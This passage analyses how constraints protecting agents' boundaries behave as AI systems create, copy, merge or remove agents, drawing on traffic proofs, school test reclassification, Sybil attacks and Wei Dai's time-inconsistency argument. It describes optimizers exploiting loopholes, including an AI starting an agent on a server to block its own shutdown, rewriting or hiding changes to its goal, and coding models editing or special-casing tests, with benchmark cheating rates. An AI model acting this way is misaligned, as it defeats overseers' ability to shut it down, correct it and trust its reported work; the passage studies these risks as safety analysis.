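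Copying an agent may also duplicate its belongings. Suppose A must always be able to open its own memory store, and someone copies A together with the store. If this rule applies to all counterparts, A1 must be able to open A2's store, which would probably breach A2's boundary. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with Elizabeth II and her father, George VI. In a world where history repeats endlessly, both have many counterparts, and each Elizabeth is the daughter of only one George. Hazen proposed replacing the single counterpart relation with a set of one-to-one relations. One would link A to A1 and A's store to A1's store, and another would do the same for A2.

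It can also matter whether the rule starts from the list or from today's agents. Suppose B had merged with D instead of C. A rule that starts from the list and protects the counterparts of those on it covers the merged agent, which is a counterpart of B. A rule that starts from today's agents and protects those that were on the list is harder to apply, because only one of the merged agent's two predecessors was on it. A similar difficulty arises for the word "actually" in Lewis's theory when something in another world has two counterparts in ours and only one fits the description. *Counterpart Theory and Actuality* (Milford 2024) discusses objections to Lewis's account by Hazen and by Fara and Williamson.

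None of this helps D in the original example, because the snapshot rule covers only A, B and C and whatever they become, and D is not a counterpart of any agent that existed at time 0. The Barcan formula fails here as it did before, and adding more clauses about counterparts cannot fix that. Only a rule under which agents are identified again at later times will cover D.

### When to check who counts

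The tracking rule does look again, but it has to say when. An action that begins at time t and ends at t+1 has one population before it, A_t, and possibly a different one after it, A_{t+1}. The rule could use either:

- **Check afterwards:** the action must leave no agent in A_{t+1} with a broken boundary.
- **Check beforehand:** the action must not break the boundary of any agent in A_t.

When the actor deletes A1, the population goes from A1, A2, D and M to A2, D and M. The check afterwards covers only the three remaining agents, who are unharmed, so the action passes. Deleting all four would also pass, because an empty population contains nobody with a broken boundary. This is the same vacuous truth as when one agent has no counterparts, applied to the whole population. The check beforehand includes A1, so it forbids the deletion.

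But checking only against the earlier population can miss harm to agents the action creates. If the actor creates D with a hidden back door through which it can rewrite D's thoughts, nobody in the earlier population is harmed. A rule meant to protect D should presumably count this as a violation, although one could reply that D never had an intact boundary to break. Checking the action against both the earlier and later populations would catch this case.

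Even the combined check fails if the actor takes two steps. Suppose it first stops giving A1 any computing time. If withholding resources crosses no boundary, as the reply about food sources in the membranes discussion suggests, this step is permitted. A1 is now a stored file that takes in no information and does nothing, so under a strict membership test it no longer counts as an agent. The actor then erases the file, which is also permitted because no agent in the population before or after this second step has lost anything.

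A snapshot rule can catch this plan if the file counts as A's counterpart, because the rule tests membership only at time 0. A tracking rule could judge each action by who existed ten steps earlier, but the plan would then work if the actor waited eleven steps before erasing the file. The same sequence of events could also happen by accident, without anyone looking for the gap.

### A proof for cars that join a road

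One can still prove that a system obeys a tracking rule while its population grows without limit. André Platzer's *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* proves this for cars on a road, where the rule is that no two existing cars are ever in the same position.

His simplest model repeats a cycle. A new car appears, it has to pass a test of compatibility with every car already on the road, and then all the cars drive on for a while. Two cars are compatible if the one in front is moving at least as fast as the one behind and accelerating at least as hard. The proof is by induction:

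1. All the cars present at the start are compatible with one another, by assumption.
2. If all existing cars are compatible when a cycle begins, they are still compatible after the new car joins, because it has passed the test against each of them.
3. Driving on preserves compatibility, since a car in front that is at least as fast and accelerates at least as hard never loses ground to the car behind.
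4. Compatible cars are in different positions, so no two cars ever collide.

Steps 2 and 3 also cover newcomers, so they supply the stronger premise that a growing population requires. The test has to cover all existing cars. Platzer warns against checking only small groups, such as every set of four neighbouring cars, because manoeuvres that are safe within each of two overlapping groups can be incompatible when the groups are combined.

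The result depends heavily on how cars enter the road. If a new car fails the test, the model discards that course of events, so the proof covers only roads where every new car passes. As Platzer puts it, a new car may not "drop right out of the sky in front of a fast car". Some such condition is unavoidable, because when he assumed only that the cars start in different positions, he found that they could collide even if all of them braked.

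A second model lets each car choose between accelerating and braking, with a limit on how long the controllers take to react. Its entry test is weaker. If car i is behind car j, the requirement is

v_i² < v_j² + 2b(x_j − x_i)

where v is a car's speed, x its position and b the braking power. This means that if both cars brake fully, the one behind will stop before it reaches the place where the one in front stops. The model assumes that all cars have the same braking power. Later work by Loos, Platzer and Nistor drops that assumption and adds multiple lanes and cars that leave the road.

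The guarantee covers only the cars that exist in whatever state the system reaches. This is harmless in Platzer's two models, where no car ever disappears, and it makes sense for real traffic, since a car that has left the road can no longer collide with anything on it. But for an agent, ceasing to exist may be the very harm the rule is supposed to prevent, so a similar proof for agents would need an additional condition on departures.

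A proof that an AI system will respect everyone's boundaries would also need a realistic assumption about when new agents arrive. A company that hosts software agents could refuse to start a new one until it had checked that the system could keep the new agent and all the others safe. Human births don't wait for such a check, so the proof can't leave out births that happen when the check would have failed.

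## How an optimizer can exploit each reading

An optimizer is an actor that searches the actions a rule allows for the one that scores highest on its goal. If cutting off A1's computing time and then erasing its file raises the score slightly, and the boundary constraint permits both steps, an optimizer that searches thoroughly enough will find that plan, even if it wishes no one harm. Which loopholes are worth finding depends heavily on whether the constraint covers a fixed list of agents or whoever exists at the time.

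### The price of protecting one more agent

Suppose the optimizer can create, copy, merge, end or reclassify agents, where reclassifying an agent means changing whether it passes the membership test. Let F_i be the set of actions that do not cross agent i's boundary, and let U(a) be the score of action a. Under a strict prohibition that covers the agents in P, the best available score is

V(P) = max { U(a) : a is in F_i for every i in P }

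An action that respects everyone in a group also respects everyone in any smaller group inside it. So adding an agent to P cannot raise V(P), and removing one cannot lower it. The rise in V(P) if agent i dropped out is what economists call a shadow price, the most that the optimizer would give up to be free of i's protection.

Suppose a server has 100 units of memory. Each agent's boundary encloses 10 units, and the optimizer may not write inside the boundary of any agent the rule covers. The optimizer scores one point for every unit it controls. Agents A, B and C are on the server when the rule takes effect, and each row of the table shows one change from this starting point.

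| Change | Best score, snapshot | Best score, tracking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| D starts up | 70 | 60 |
| B and C merge into M, which needs only 10 units | 80 if M counts as B or C, 90 if it counts as neither | 80 |
| A loses its computing time and fails the membership test | 70 if the stored file still counts as A | 80 |
| A breaks down for good | 80 | 80 |
| A breaks down for good and E replaces it | 80 | 70 |

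The optimizer may overwrite D under the snapshot reading, so D doesn't affect the score. Under the tracking reading, D lowers the score by 10 points, so the optimizer would give up to 10 points to prevent D from starting. The merger helps the optimizer under both readings because two agents then take up the space of one.

The table leaves out anything agents contribute. If D would do work worth 15 points, the optimizer would gain a net 5 by starting it, even under the tracking reading. It would gain the full 15 from a program that did the same work but failed the membership test, so a tracking rule also rewards designing useful minds that don't qualify as agents. The model holds the optimizer's goal fixed, although a real system might be able to rewrite it.

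### Newcomers outside a fixed list

Under the snapshot reading, the optimizer cannot loosen the constraint by creating agents, but the constraint does not protect the agents it creates. It can create minds after the list of protected agents is fixed, then experiment on them or overwork them. If copies don't inherit protection, it can copy a protected agent and experiment on the copy.

Under the snapshot reading, an optimizer can also wait for the protected agents to die. Suppose it can build only one dam, which is worth 100 points if the dam may flood a certain farm and 60 if it must spare the farm. The boundary of the family living there includes the fence around their land. If the optimizer values a result 1% less for each year of delay, it will prefer waiting up to 50 years for the last listed resident to die over building the 60-point dam now, because 100 × 0.99^50 is about 60.5. Children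 born on the farm in the meantime don't lengthen the wait, because they aren't on the list. Under the tracking reading they would lengthen it, possibly forever, so the optimizer would do better if the family had no children.

In the earlier example, a malicious actor hurts Steve by secretly creating and mistreating minds he cares about, and those minds are also newcomers. A snapshot rule issued before the actor creates them permits the plan, while a tracking rule forbids it if the minds pass the membership test. An actor without malice might also use such minds, for instance to put pressure on Steve, though it would then have to tell him about them.

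An optimizer under a snapshot rule has more reason to exploit newcomers if they bring resources. If the company that runs the server gave every new agent 10 extra units of memory, the optimizer could start agents just to take that memory.

Something like this happened in PolyWorld, a simulation that Larry Yaeger built in the early 1990s. Its simple creatures have small neural networks and move around a flat world, where they eat, fight and mate. *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger's commentary on recordings of the simulation, describes populations of "indolent cannibals" that evolved to stay in one place, where they mated with, killed and ate one another. At that stage, parents gave no energy to their offspring, and the program gave every newborn a good supply. Yaeger then changed the program so that newborns got their energy from their parents. Clusters and moving swarms still appeared, but the static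 cannibal colonies did not return.

The resemblance to a boundary rule is limited, because PolyWorld had no rule against killing and its creatures evolved their habits instead of planning them. Food may not have been the main attraction. When Yaeger removed the food that dead creatures left behind, similar colonies still evolved, apparently because mates were easy to find there. Still, his remedy is relevant to the snapshot reading, because it reduced what creatures gained from newcomers without protecting the newcomers.

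### Shrinking the population

Under the tracking reading, the optimizer gains whenever the population it has to respect shrinks. The rule still forbids killing, at least if it protects the agents that existed just before each action. But preventing a birth doesn't cross any existing agent's boundary, so an optimizer could make it expensive to raise children or decline to run new software. It could also encourage agents to merge, or cause them to fail the membership test.

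Economists have studied the last of these methods in schools. In the 1996–97 school year, Florida introduced a test called the FCAT and used the results to identify low-performing schools. Pupils in most disability categories didn't count towards a school's results, and staff had some discretion over who belonged in those categories. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, investigated whether schools used this discretion to exclude weak pupils from their results. They had records for every child from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties from 1991 to 1999, about 4.3 million pupil-years. Their model compares each child with the same child at other times, so fixed differences between children cannot explain the results.

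After testing began, the chance that a child had a test-exempt disability label rose by 5.6 percentage points, a large increase given that 8.9% of the sample had one. But these labels were already becoming more common before the test. With a time trend in the model, the estimated rise is 1.0 point for better-off pupils and 4.9 points for those poor enough to qualify for free school lunches. Figlio and Getzler also had earlier test scores for two counties. The estimates for those counties, with a separate trend for each income group, are 1.2 and 2.8 points.

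The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its timing is quite persuasive. Fourth grade was the first in which test results had consequences for the school. The share of poor, unlabeled third-graders who had a label a year later rose from 3.3% to 3.8% once testing began. Figlio and Getzler found no significant change between any other pair of early grades. They also found that pupils with low scores the year before were more likely to gain a label, especially in high-poverty schools, which were at greater risk from the results.

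Studies elsewhere provide similar evidence. Figlio and Getzler describe work by Cullen and Reback, who used sharp thresholds in the Texas reward system to show that schools there influenced which pupils counted. In Chicago, Jacob found that low-achieving pupils in struggling schools were the most likely to enter special education.

A school's result was an average, so the school gained only by excluding weak pupils from it. Under a strict prohibition, an optimizer gains by excluding from protection any agent whose boundary is in its way. The cases are otherwise similar. The schools applied the membership test themselves, as an AI system might under a tracking rule. The reclassified children still existed, and the label could greatly change their education, just as an agent that fails a membership test can still be harmed.

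### When it pays to add agents

A tracking rule that forbids every violation gives the optimizer no reason to create more agents, since each new agent adds a boundary it must avoid. The optimizer does have a reason if the rule tolerates some violations. Suppose the rule lets it violate the boundaries of at most 1% of agents. With 100 agents, it may violate the boundaries of only one. If it creates 900 more and leaves them all alone, it may violate the boundaries of ten of the original 100.

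A cap of c on the share of agents violated permits k violations only if the population is at least k/c. With a 1% cap, each further violation requires 100 more agents, so an optimizer gains from flooding the population if a violation is worth more than the cost of creating 100 agents. A violation would rarely be worth that much if the new agents had to be human children. But if copying a software agent costs one cent, the 100 copies needed for each further violation cost a dollar.

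A fixed list prevents this by leaving newcomers out of the calculation, unless copies inherit places on the list. The table shows how some other rules respond to changes in the population they count.

| Rule | Effect of adding an unharmed agent | Effect of losing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The actor may violate nobody's boundary | Can only tighten the rule | Can only loosen it |
| The score is that of the worst-off agent | Cannot raise the score | Raises the score if that agent alone was worst off |
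| The actor may violate at most 1% of agents | Leaves room for more violations | Leaves more room if the actor had violated that agent, less if not |
| At least 1,000 agents must stay unharmed | Leaves another agent open to harm | Leaves one fewer open to harm, if that agent was unharmed |
| A majority of agents must approve | Helps if the newcomer votes with the optimizer | Helps if that agent would have voted against |
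| Every agent gets an equal share of a resource | Helps whoever controls the newcomer | Increases everyone else's share |

The second row is davidad's scoring rule for his night watchman. It doesn't reward creating contented citizens, but it does reward losing the most miserable one, so it needs protection against shrinking the set of citizens, just as a strict prohibition does.

Copying has the most direct effect on votes and shares. If four agents divide 100 units of land equally, each gets 25. If one of them makes six copies of itself, there are ten agents, and the original and its copies together get 70 units in an equal division and have seven of the ten votes. Human politics has slower ways of changing who votes, such as moving people into a district.

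Figlio and Getzler also predicted flooding in schools. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required separate minimum pass rates for several groups of pupils, including those with disabilities. A school could raise the rate for that group by adding "ringers", such as strong pupils with mild dyslexia who would not otherwise have had a disability label. If 8 of 20 pupils in the group pass, the rate is 40%, and adding ten who will all pass raises it to 60%. Their data end in 1999, before the Act, so they cannot test this prediction about incentives.

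An optimizer can gain from flooding even under a strict prohibition, if the prohibition also binds other people. Suppose the operators of an AI system may not cross anyone's boundary, and the only way to shut the system down is to switch off a particular server. The system could start a new agent on that server, so that shutting the system down would violate the prohibition. This would fail under the snapshot reading, because the new agent has no protection.

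### False identities and real copies

Computer networks have a similar problem when they count participants. In a peer-to-peer network, where computers deal with one another directly, a user might store the same file on several machines so that no single hostile owner can destroy it. This helps only if different owners control the machines. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, gives that name to an attack in which one participant poses as many. He considers how a computer could detect the attack without a trusted authority to certify identities. It could, for example, make each identity solve a difficult puzzle within a time limit, but he proves that such checks have serious limits:

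- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest machine that the network accepts can support ten identities.
- If the checks take place at different times, an attacker can use the same resources again for each check and acquire any number of identities.
- If the network admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch, a group of attackers with q identities can admit as many more as they like.
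- If the honest machines don't coordinate when they run their checks, even the weakest attacker can obtain about one identity for every q honest machines.

False identities reduce how many attackers a network can withstand. If a network works as long as no more than 30% of identities are hostile, and each attacker has ten identities, then it can tolerate attackers as only 3% of the real participants. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, an attack using false identities is always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

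A boundary rule that works by majority vote or percentage has the same weakness, but the same remedy may not work. An authority can defeat a Sybil attack by certifying one identity for each real participant. If an optimizer makes 900 copies of a software agent, however, they may all be real agents, in which case an honest authority would have to certify every one. Requiring each agent to solve a puzzle would at least force the optimizer to spend computing power on every copy.

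Douceur's result about timing applies more directly. Suppose an official applies the membership test to software agents one after another. An optimizer could run ten agents in turn on hardware that can support only one, and each would pass. The official would then count ten agents although no more than one ever ran at a time. To prevent this, the official would have to test them all simultaneously.

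### Coding models that change the tests

Programmers often ask an AI model to write code until all the tests pass. This instruction has the same logical form as a tracking rule, because it applies to whichever tests exist when someone runs them. The model can therefore satisfy it by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes such changes as "test-oracle tampering", which also includes changing a test's expected output and marking a test to be skipped. Like a reclassified pupil, a skipped test is still there but no longer counts.

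Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models exploit tests in this way. They altered some tests in two standard collections of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification or each other. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed must have cheated. On realistic tasks involving several files, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when a single expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained tasks with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

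On the multi-file tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including special-casing, in which the program checks for a test's input and returns the answer needed to pass.

Newer models still cheat on such tasks, but few do it by editing tests. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small tasks and told them not to modify the test file. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts.

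| Model | Attempts with cheating | Attempts with edited tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The models changed the tests in only 27 of the 467 attempts that involved cheating, about 6%. In the rest, they changed their own programs to give the answer the faulty test expected. In one report, Qwen described its edit to the test file as fixing a bug.

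Contradictory tests are an imperfect way to measure cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests can lead a model to make a repair and openly say so. Similarly, Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 attempts in Ozer and Nti's experiment, but its report clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those 83. The instructions were also ambiguous, because they told models to follow the specification but said that a task was complete when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification takes priority and that a model should leave the faulty test failing, no model cheated in 280 further attempts.

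Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. Phan and colleagues designed tasks that look possible to complete honestly but let an agent cheat by, for example, reading a file that contains the answers. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating rates of nine current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

A test has no interests, so none of these figures indicates how readily a model would harm an agent. But the experiments with contradictory tests show that some models will change which requirements they have to meet, against an explicit instruction, when that is an easy way to succeed. A system that had to respect whoever passed a membership test would have a similar opportunity if it could influence the result.

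Zhong and colleagues also tried the equivalent of a snapshot rule. They made the tests read-only and restored the original versions before scoring. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't prevent special-casing. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks.

A snapshot rule doesn't cover agents that appear later, just as a fixed set of tests doesn't cover everything a program should do. *SpecBench* (2026) compares programs' pass rates on tests their author could see with their pass rates on tests held back until the end, using 30 large programming tasks that range from file parsers to operating system kernels. Some coding agents stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the program.

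## Goals that refer to whoever exists now

So far the boundary constraint has only limited how the optimizer could pursue its own goal. A goal can also refer to a changing population. A developer might tell an AI system to satisfy the preferences of the people who exist now. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* that a system able to change its own goal would replace "the people who exist now" with a fixed list of people. If the same argument applied to boundary constraints, a capable system would have reason to turn a tracking rule into a snapshot rule.

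### Three ways to add up preferences

Preference utilitarians want the outcome that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. In May 2007, a member of Felicifa, an online utilitarian community, asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Wei Dai starts from this question.

Let u_i(w) measure how well a complete history of the world, w, satisfies person i's preferences. Wei Dai considers three goals for a superintelligent AI system. Each is a sum of u_i(w), but over different people:

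- **U** counts everyone who exists at any time in w.
- **U′** counts everyone who exists at the time of the decision.
- **U″** counts everyone who existed at a fixed time, T0.

Under U, the system might kill everyone alive and create new people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade existing people to be content with the world as it is. The victims still count, because they lived in w, but enough contented newcomers can outweigh them. If killing ten people lowers each person's score from 5 to −20, the loss is 250 points, so adding 300 newcomers with one point each still raises the total.

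U′, the tracking version of the goal, removes the reward for replacing people because newcomers don't exist when the system decides. U″ is the snapshot version. U′ also fits the common view that adding people with good lives is neither good nor bad in itself. The philosopher John Broome calls this view the basic intuition in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996). He observes that economists who estimate the value of saving a young person's life almost never count the person's future children and grandchildren.

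The difficulty with U′ is that it changes over time. Wei Dai's argument has four premises:

1. At each moment, the system ranks possible histories by the preferences of the people alive at that moment.
2. Births and deaths change who is alive, so the ranking will change too.
3. The system foresees this and can rewrite its own goal.
4. By its present ranking, the future will go better if its later actions also follow that ranking.

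The system should therefore replace U′ with U″ immediately, which sets T0 to the moment of the rewrite. Its goal is then stable. But Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want the whole future to depend only on the preferences of those alive at an arbitrary moment.

### A birth that reverses the ranking

Suppose an AI system manages the money of a family with one child, Ana. In the first period, it decides whether to pay for the treatment that her parents need to have a second child, Ben. In the second period, it divides the remaining money between the children. The parents do equally well whatever happens, so we can leave them out of the calculations. The scores below come from Broome's example in *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton 1994).

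| Plan | Ana | Ben | U′ before Ben's birth | U′ after Ben's birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 5 | – | 5 | – |
| Treatment, then favour Ana | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Treatment, then divide equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Before Ben's birth, U′ counts only Ana, and the best plan is to pay for the treatment and then favour her. Once Ben exists, U′ counts both children, and equal division scores higher, 8 to 7. The system is time-inconsistent because it ranks the same plans differently at different times and abandons the plan it started with.

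What happens depends on what the system can foresee and control:

- If it doesn't foresee the change, it pays for the treatment and later divides the money equally. Ana gets 4, the worst result by the original ranking.
- If it foresees the change but can't prevent it, it knows that it will never carry out the plan worth 6. It refuses to pay for the treatment, and Ana gets 5.
- If it can also rewrite its goal, it fixes the list as it stands before Ben's birth, pays for the treatment and favours Ana. She gets 6 and Ben gets 1.

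Giving newcomers partial weight may not prevent the reversal. The economist Partha Dasgupta suggests that each population should count its own members fully and everyone else at some lower weight, r. Before Ben's birth, favouring Ana scores 6 + r, while equal division scores 4 + 4r. Favouring Ana wins whenever r is less than two-thirds, so the birth still reverses the ranking.

Dasgupta deals with this by adding a two-step procedure. For each population that might exist, the decision-makers first find the plan that population would rank highest. They then choose among those plans by their own ranking. Ana and Ben together would rank equal division highest, so the choice is between equal division and having no second child. If newcomers have no weight, having no second child wins, with 5 against 4 for equal division. The forum post *Repugnance and replacement* similarly suggests that if people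 would switch to a fairer plan as soon as the newcomers existed, they should rule out the unfair plan first and then compare the remaining plans.

Broome, in his half of Broome and Morton, objects that this makes the rankings hard to understand. Suppose the parents could settle the division before conceiving Ben. Favouring Ana is better by the existing population's ranking, yet Dasgupta's procedure requires equal division. Broome asks what it means to call a plan better relative to a population that ought not to choose it. This is a serious objection to the procedure as a theory of value, but it matters less to a developer who only wants a safeguard. The procedure excludes the plan that makes rewriting the goal attractive, because Ana and Ben together would reject it.

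### Consistency by counting everyone

The reversal also disappears if the system counts Ben from the start. In *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights* (Hammond 1988), Peter Hammond examined which social rules remain dynamically consistent when decisions can change the population, meaning that nobody following them later has reason to abandon the plan. He concluded that the rule must be classical utilitarianism, given a form of ethical liberalism, a weak continuity condition, and the assumption that distant ancestors are ethically irrelevant. That last assumption presumably excludes U″, which is also consistent but would still depend on the people of T0 long after their deaths.

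Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, propose a related goal that they show to be dynamically consistent even when people can choose the size of each generation:

W = Σ_t σ_t Σ_{i in G_t} u(y_i)

G_t is the set of people in generation t, y_i is everything relevant about person i's life, and σ_t is the probability that no natural catastrophe has ended humanity by generation t. A person who never exists scores zero. If Ana and Ben belong to the same generation and u gives their scores, equal division is the best plan both before and after the birth.

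The function u is the same for everyone, so making people easier to satisfy doesn't automatically raise W. But creating people does raise it if their lives score above zero, and replacing people can raise it if the new lives score high enough. Hammond acknowledged that his earlier result had a related problem, the "repugnant conclusion" that it may be desirable to have many poor people. He preferred to avoid this conclusion by recognising that potential parents have a legitimate interest in the size of their families.

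Wei Dai mentions a broader possibility, from the economist Robin Hanson, of counting past people, future people and people who could exist but never will. This requires deciding how much weight to give each person's preferences. A commenter on the essay points out that weighting every logically possible set of preferences equally provides no guidance, because each set has an exact opposite that cancels it.

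### Whether the system would rewrite its goal

Another commenter argues that only a badly programmed system would replace U′ with U″, because "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. Wei Dai takes it to mean today's ranking of the whole future. It could also mean a single formula that scores what happens at each moment by the preferences of the people alive at that moment. A system following this formula would have no reason to adopt U″, which would score the same history differently. But it could again raise its score by filling the future with people who are easy to satisfy, which was the original problem.

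Even on Wei Dai's interpretation, a system might not change its goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose reward function, the program that scores their results, can change while they run. At each step, the agent evaluates the future with its current reward function. U′ works the same way, except that births and deaths cause the changes.

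The paper distinguishes two kinds of agent, with TI standing for time inconsistency. A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will follow a different reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will go on following the present one. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when either kind would want to influence its reward function. They make three assumptions:

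- **Private:** the reward function doesn't directly affect the world, for instance by changing how people treat the agent.
- **Uninformative:** the reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop.
- **State-based:** the reward at each time depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent will have by then.

Under these assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. This supports AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will try to keep their goals. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based.

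Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The user corrects it if the agent comes by, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. A TI-considering agent does best by avoiding both the user and those squares and collecting rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

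These results describe optimal behaviour in a model, and it is less clear which kind of agent ordinary training produces. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of the learning algorithm SARSA may naturally take the change into account, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may naturally ignore it.

Wei Dai's third premise therefore has to be stronger than it looks, because the system must be able to foresee the change in its goal and must also use that forecast when it plans. In the family example, a TI-ignoring system pays for the treatment and then divides the money equally. This is the worst outcome by its first ranking, but it gives the two children the largest total. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

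The assumptions are also less secure when the goal depends on who exists. If parents can see that a system has stopped counting newborns, some may try to shut it down. The goal is then no longer private, and the system has a reason either to leave the goal unchanged or to hide the change. A TI-considering system that can't edit its own code may also preserve its goal by controlling the population, as the system in the example does when it refuses to pay for the treatment.

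### When the same people change their minds

Fixing the list of people doesn't fully answer the question on Felicifa, which was about changing people's preferences. U′ removes the reward for persuasion only if it uses the preferences that people hold when the system decides. If it counts the same people but uses whatever they come to prefer later, the system is still rewarded for persuading them. Someone has to choose a date for the list of people and a date for their preferences, just as they would for a list of protected agents and the test of agency.

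Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine the choice of date for a single user. In one example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who does. The system could have either of two goals:

- **Initial preferences:** score every step by what Bob wanted at the start.
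- **Real-time preferences:** score each step by what Bob wants at that step.

With real-time preferences, exposing Bob scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is always to expose him. The goal therefore rewards the system for influencing Bob in a way he originally opposed.

If the system uses Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would have kept showing him conspiracy theories whatever he came to think later. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, a user who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

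Both goals resemble current practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks implicitly use real-time preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers may come close to using initial preferences when they first train a model to predict what people want and then train an AI system to get high scores from that model.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, and found flaws in all of them. Some reward undesirable influence on those preferences. Others are so cautious that doing nothing is the best action in many settings. They still hope AI assistants can make acceptable trade-offs, since people help one another without a general theory of whose preferences count and when.

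They also point out that the mathematics may not determine which preferences deserve priority, because the same numbers can fit a case in which the influence seems welcome. A reluctant Bob who came to love exercise could have the same scores. Births raise the same difficulty. The numbers in the family example would not change if Ben were a software agent someone started only to claim a share of the money, rather than a wanted child.

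Later work has looked more closely at which changes in people's preferences an AI system should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose judgments about who should receive a kidney change when they see the same case again. A later answer may deserve priority if it reflects more careful thought, but it may be right to ignore other changes. The paper therefore argues that developers need to understand why a preference changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system with a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent longer-term commitments, and that a system may help create the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. If developers measure only how well a system satisfies preferences, they can't distinguish one that respects its users from one that has changed what they want.

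### Whether the argument applies to prohibitions

Wei Dai's argument is about a goal that ranks whole futures, and a prohibition on present acts doesn't rank futures. Suppose a system under a tracking rule considers starting a new agent, D, and then destroying it. The rule forbids the second step whether the system checks the plan before D exists or afterwards. The rule stays the same when the set of protected agents changes, so the system has no earlier ranking to preserve.

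The inconsistency returns if the system tests whole plans against today's population. D isn't in that population, so the plan passes today and fails as soon as D exists.

The problem also returns if someone turns the prohibition into a goal. davidad's night watchman scores a plan by its worst-off citizen, and scores are zero or below. Suppose one plan leaves every present citizen at −1 but a future child at −10, while another leaves everyone at −3. If only present citizens count, the watchman prefers the first plan, which scores −1 against −3. After the child is born, the first plan scores −10, so the watchman prefers the second. A watchman that foresaw this would have a reason to close the list of citizens before the birth.

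A prohibition gives a system no reason to rewrite that prohibition, but the system's other goals may. In the earlier server example, changing the tracking rule to a snapshot rule before D starts would save the optimizer 10 units of memory. Deleting the rule would give it all 100, and an optimizer under a snapshot rule has the same reason to delete its rule. So the argument that U′ tends to turn into U″ suggests that both kinds of constraint need protection from the system they bind, but it doesn't show that tracking constraints tend to turn into snapshot constraints. Editing a rule crosses nobody's boundary, so the developer would need either a separate prohibition on editing it or a system that ignores such changes when planning, as a TI-ignoring agent does.

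A rule that covers only present acts also permits some delayed harms. Suppose a system buries toxic waste in a container that will leak under a school in 80 years. Burying the container crosses nobody's boundary, and the system may no longer be acting when the container leaks. To forbid the burial, the rule has to cover delayed effects, and it then has to specify whether it protects children born after the burial.

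One solution is to forbid any act that leads to crossing the boundary of someone who exists when the crossing happens. Given the same forecast, the rule forbids the same acts no matter when someone applies it, so it is time-consistent. But the system has to predict who will exist, and it could make the burial permissible by ensuring that nobody is there when the container leaks.

### Whose wishes coherent extrapolated volition starts from

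Researchers have had a similar dispute about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal that early AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for a superintelligent AI. He meant it only for developers extremely confident that they could align such an AI with a complicated target. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only where most of them would agree.

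Arbital defends starting from people now alive largely on political grounds. These are the people who take part in the current political process and could withdraw their support from the project. The group is also a Schelling point, a choice people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out as simple.

Others can still benefit indirectly, because the system would protect animals or consult the dead if living people would want that on reflection. Including all mammals from the start might be an irreversible mistake, since people might regret having included their extrapolated wishes. The dead can't object to being left out, and Arbital gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

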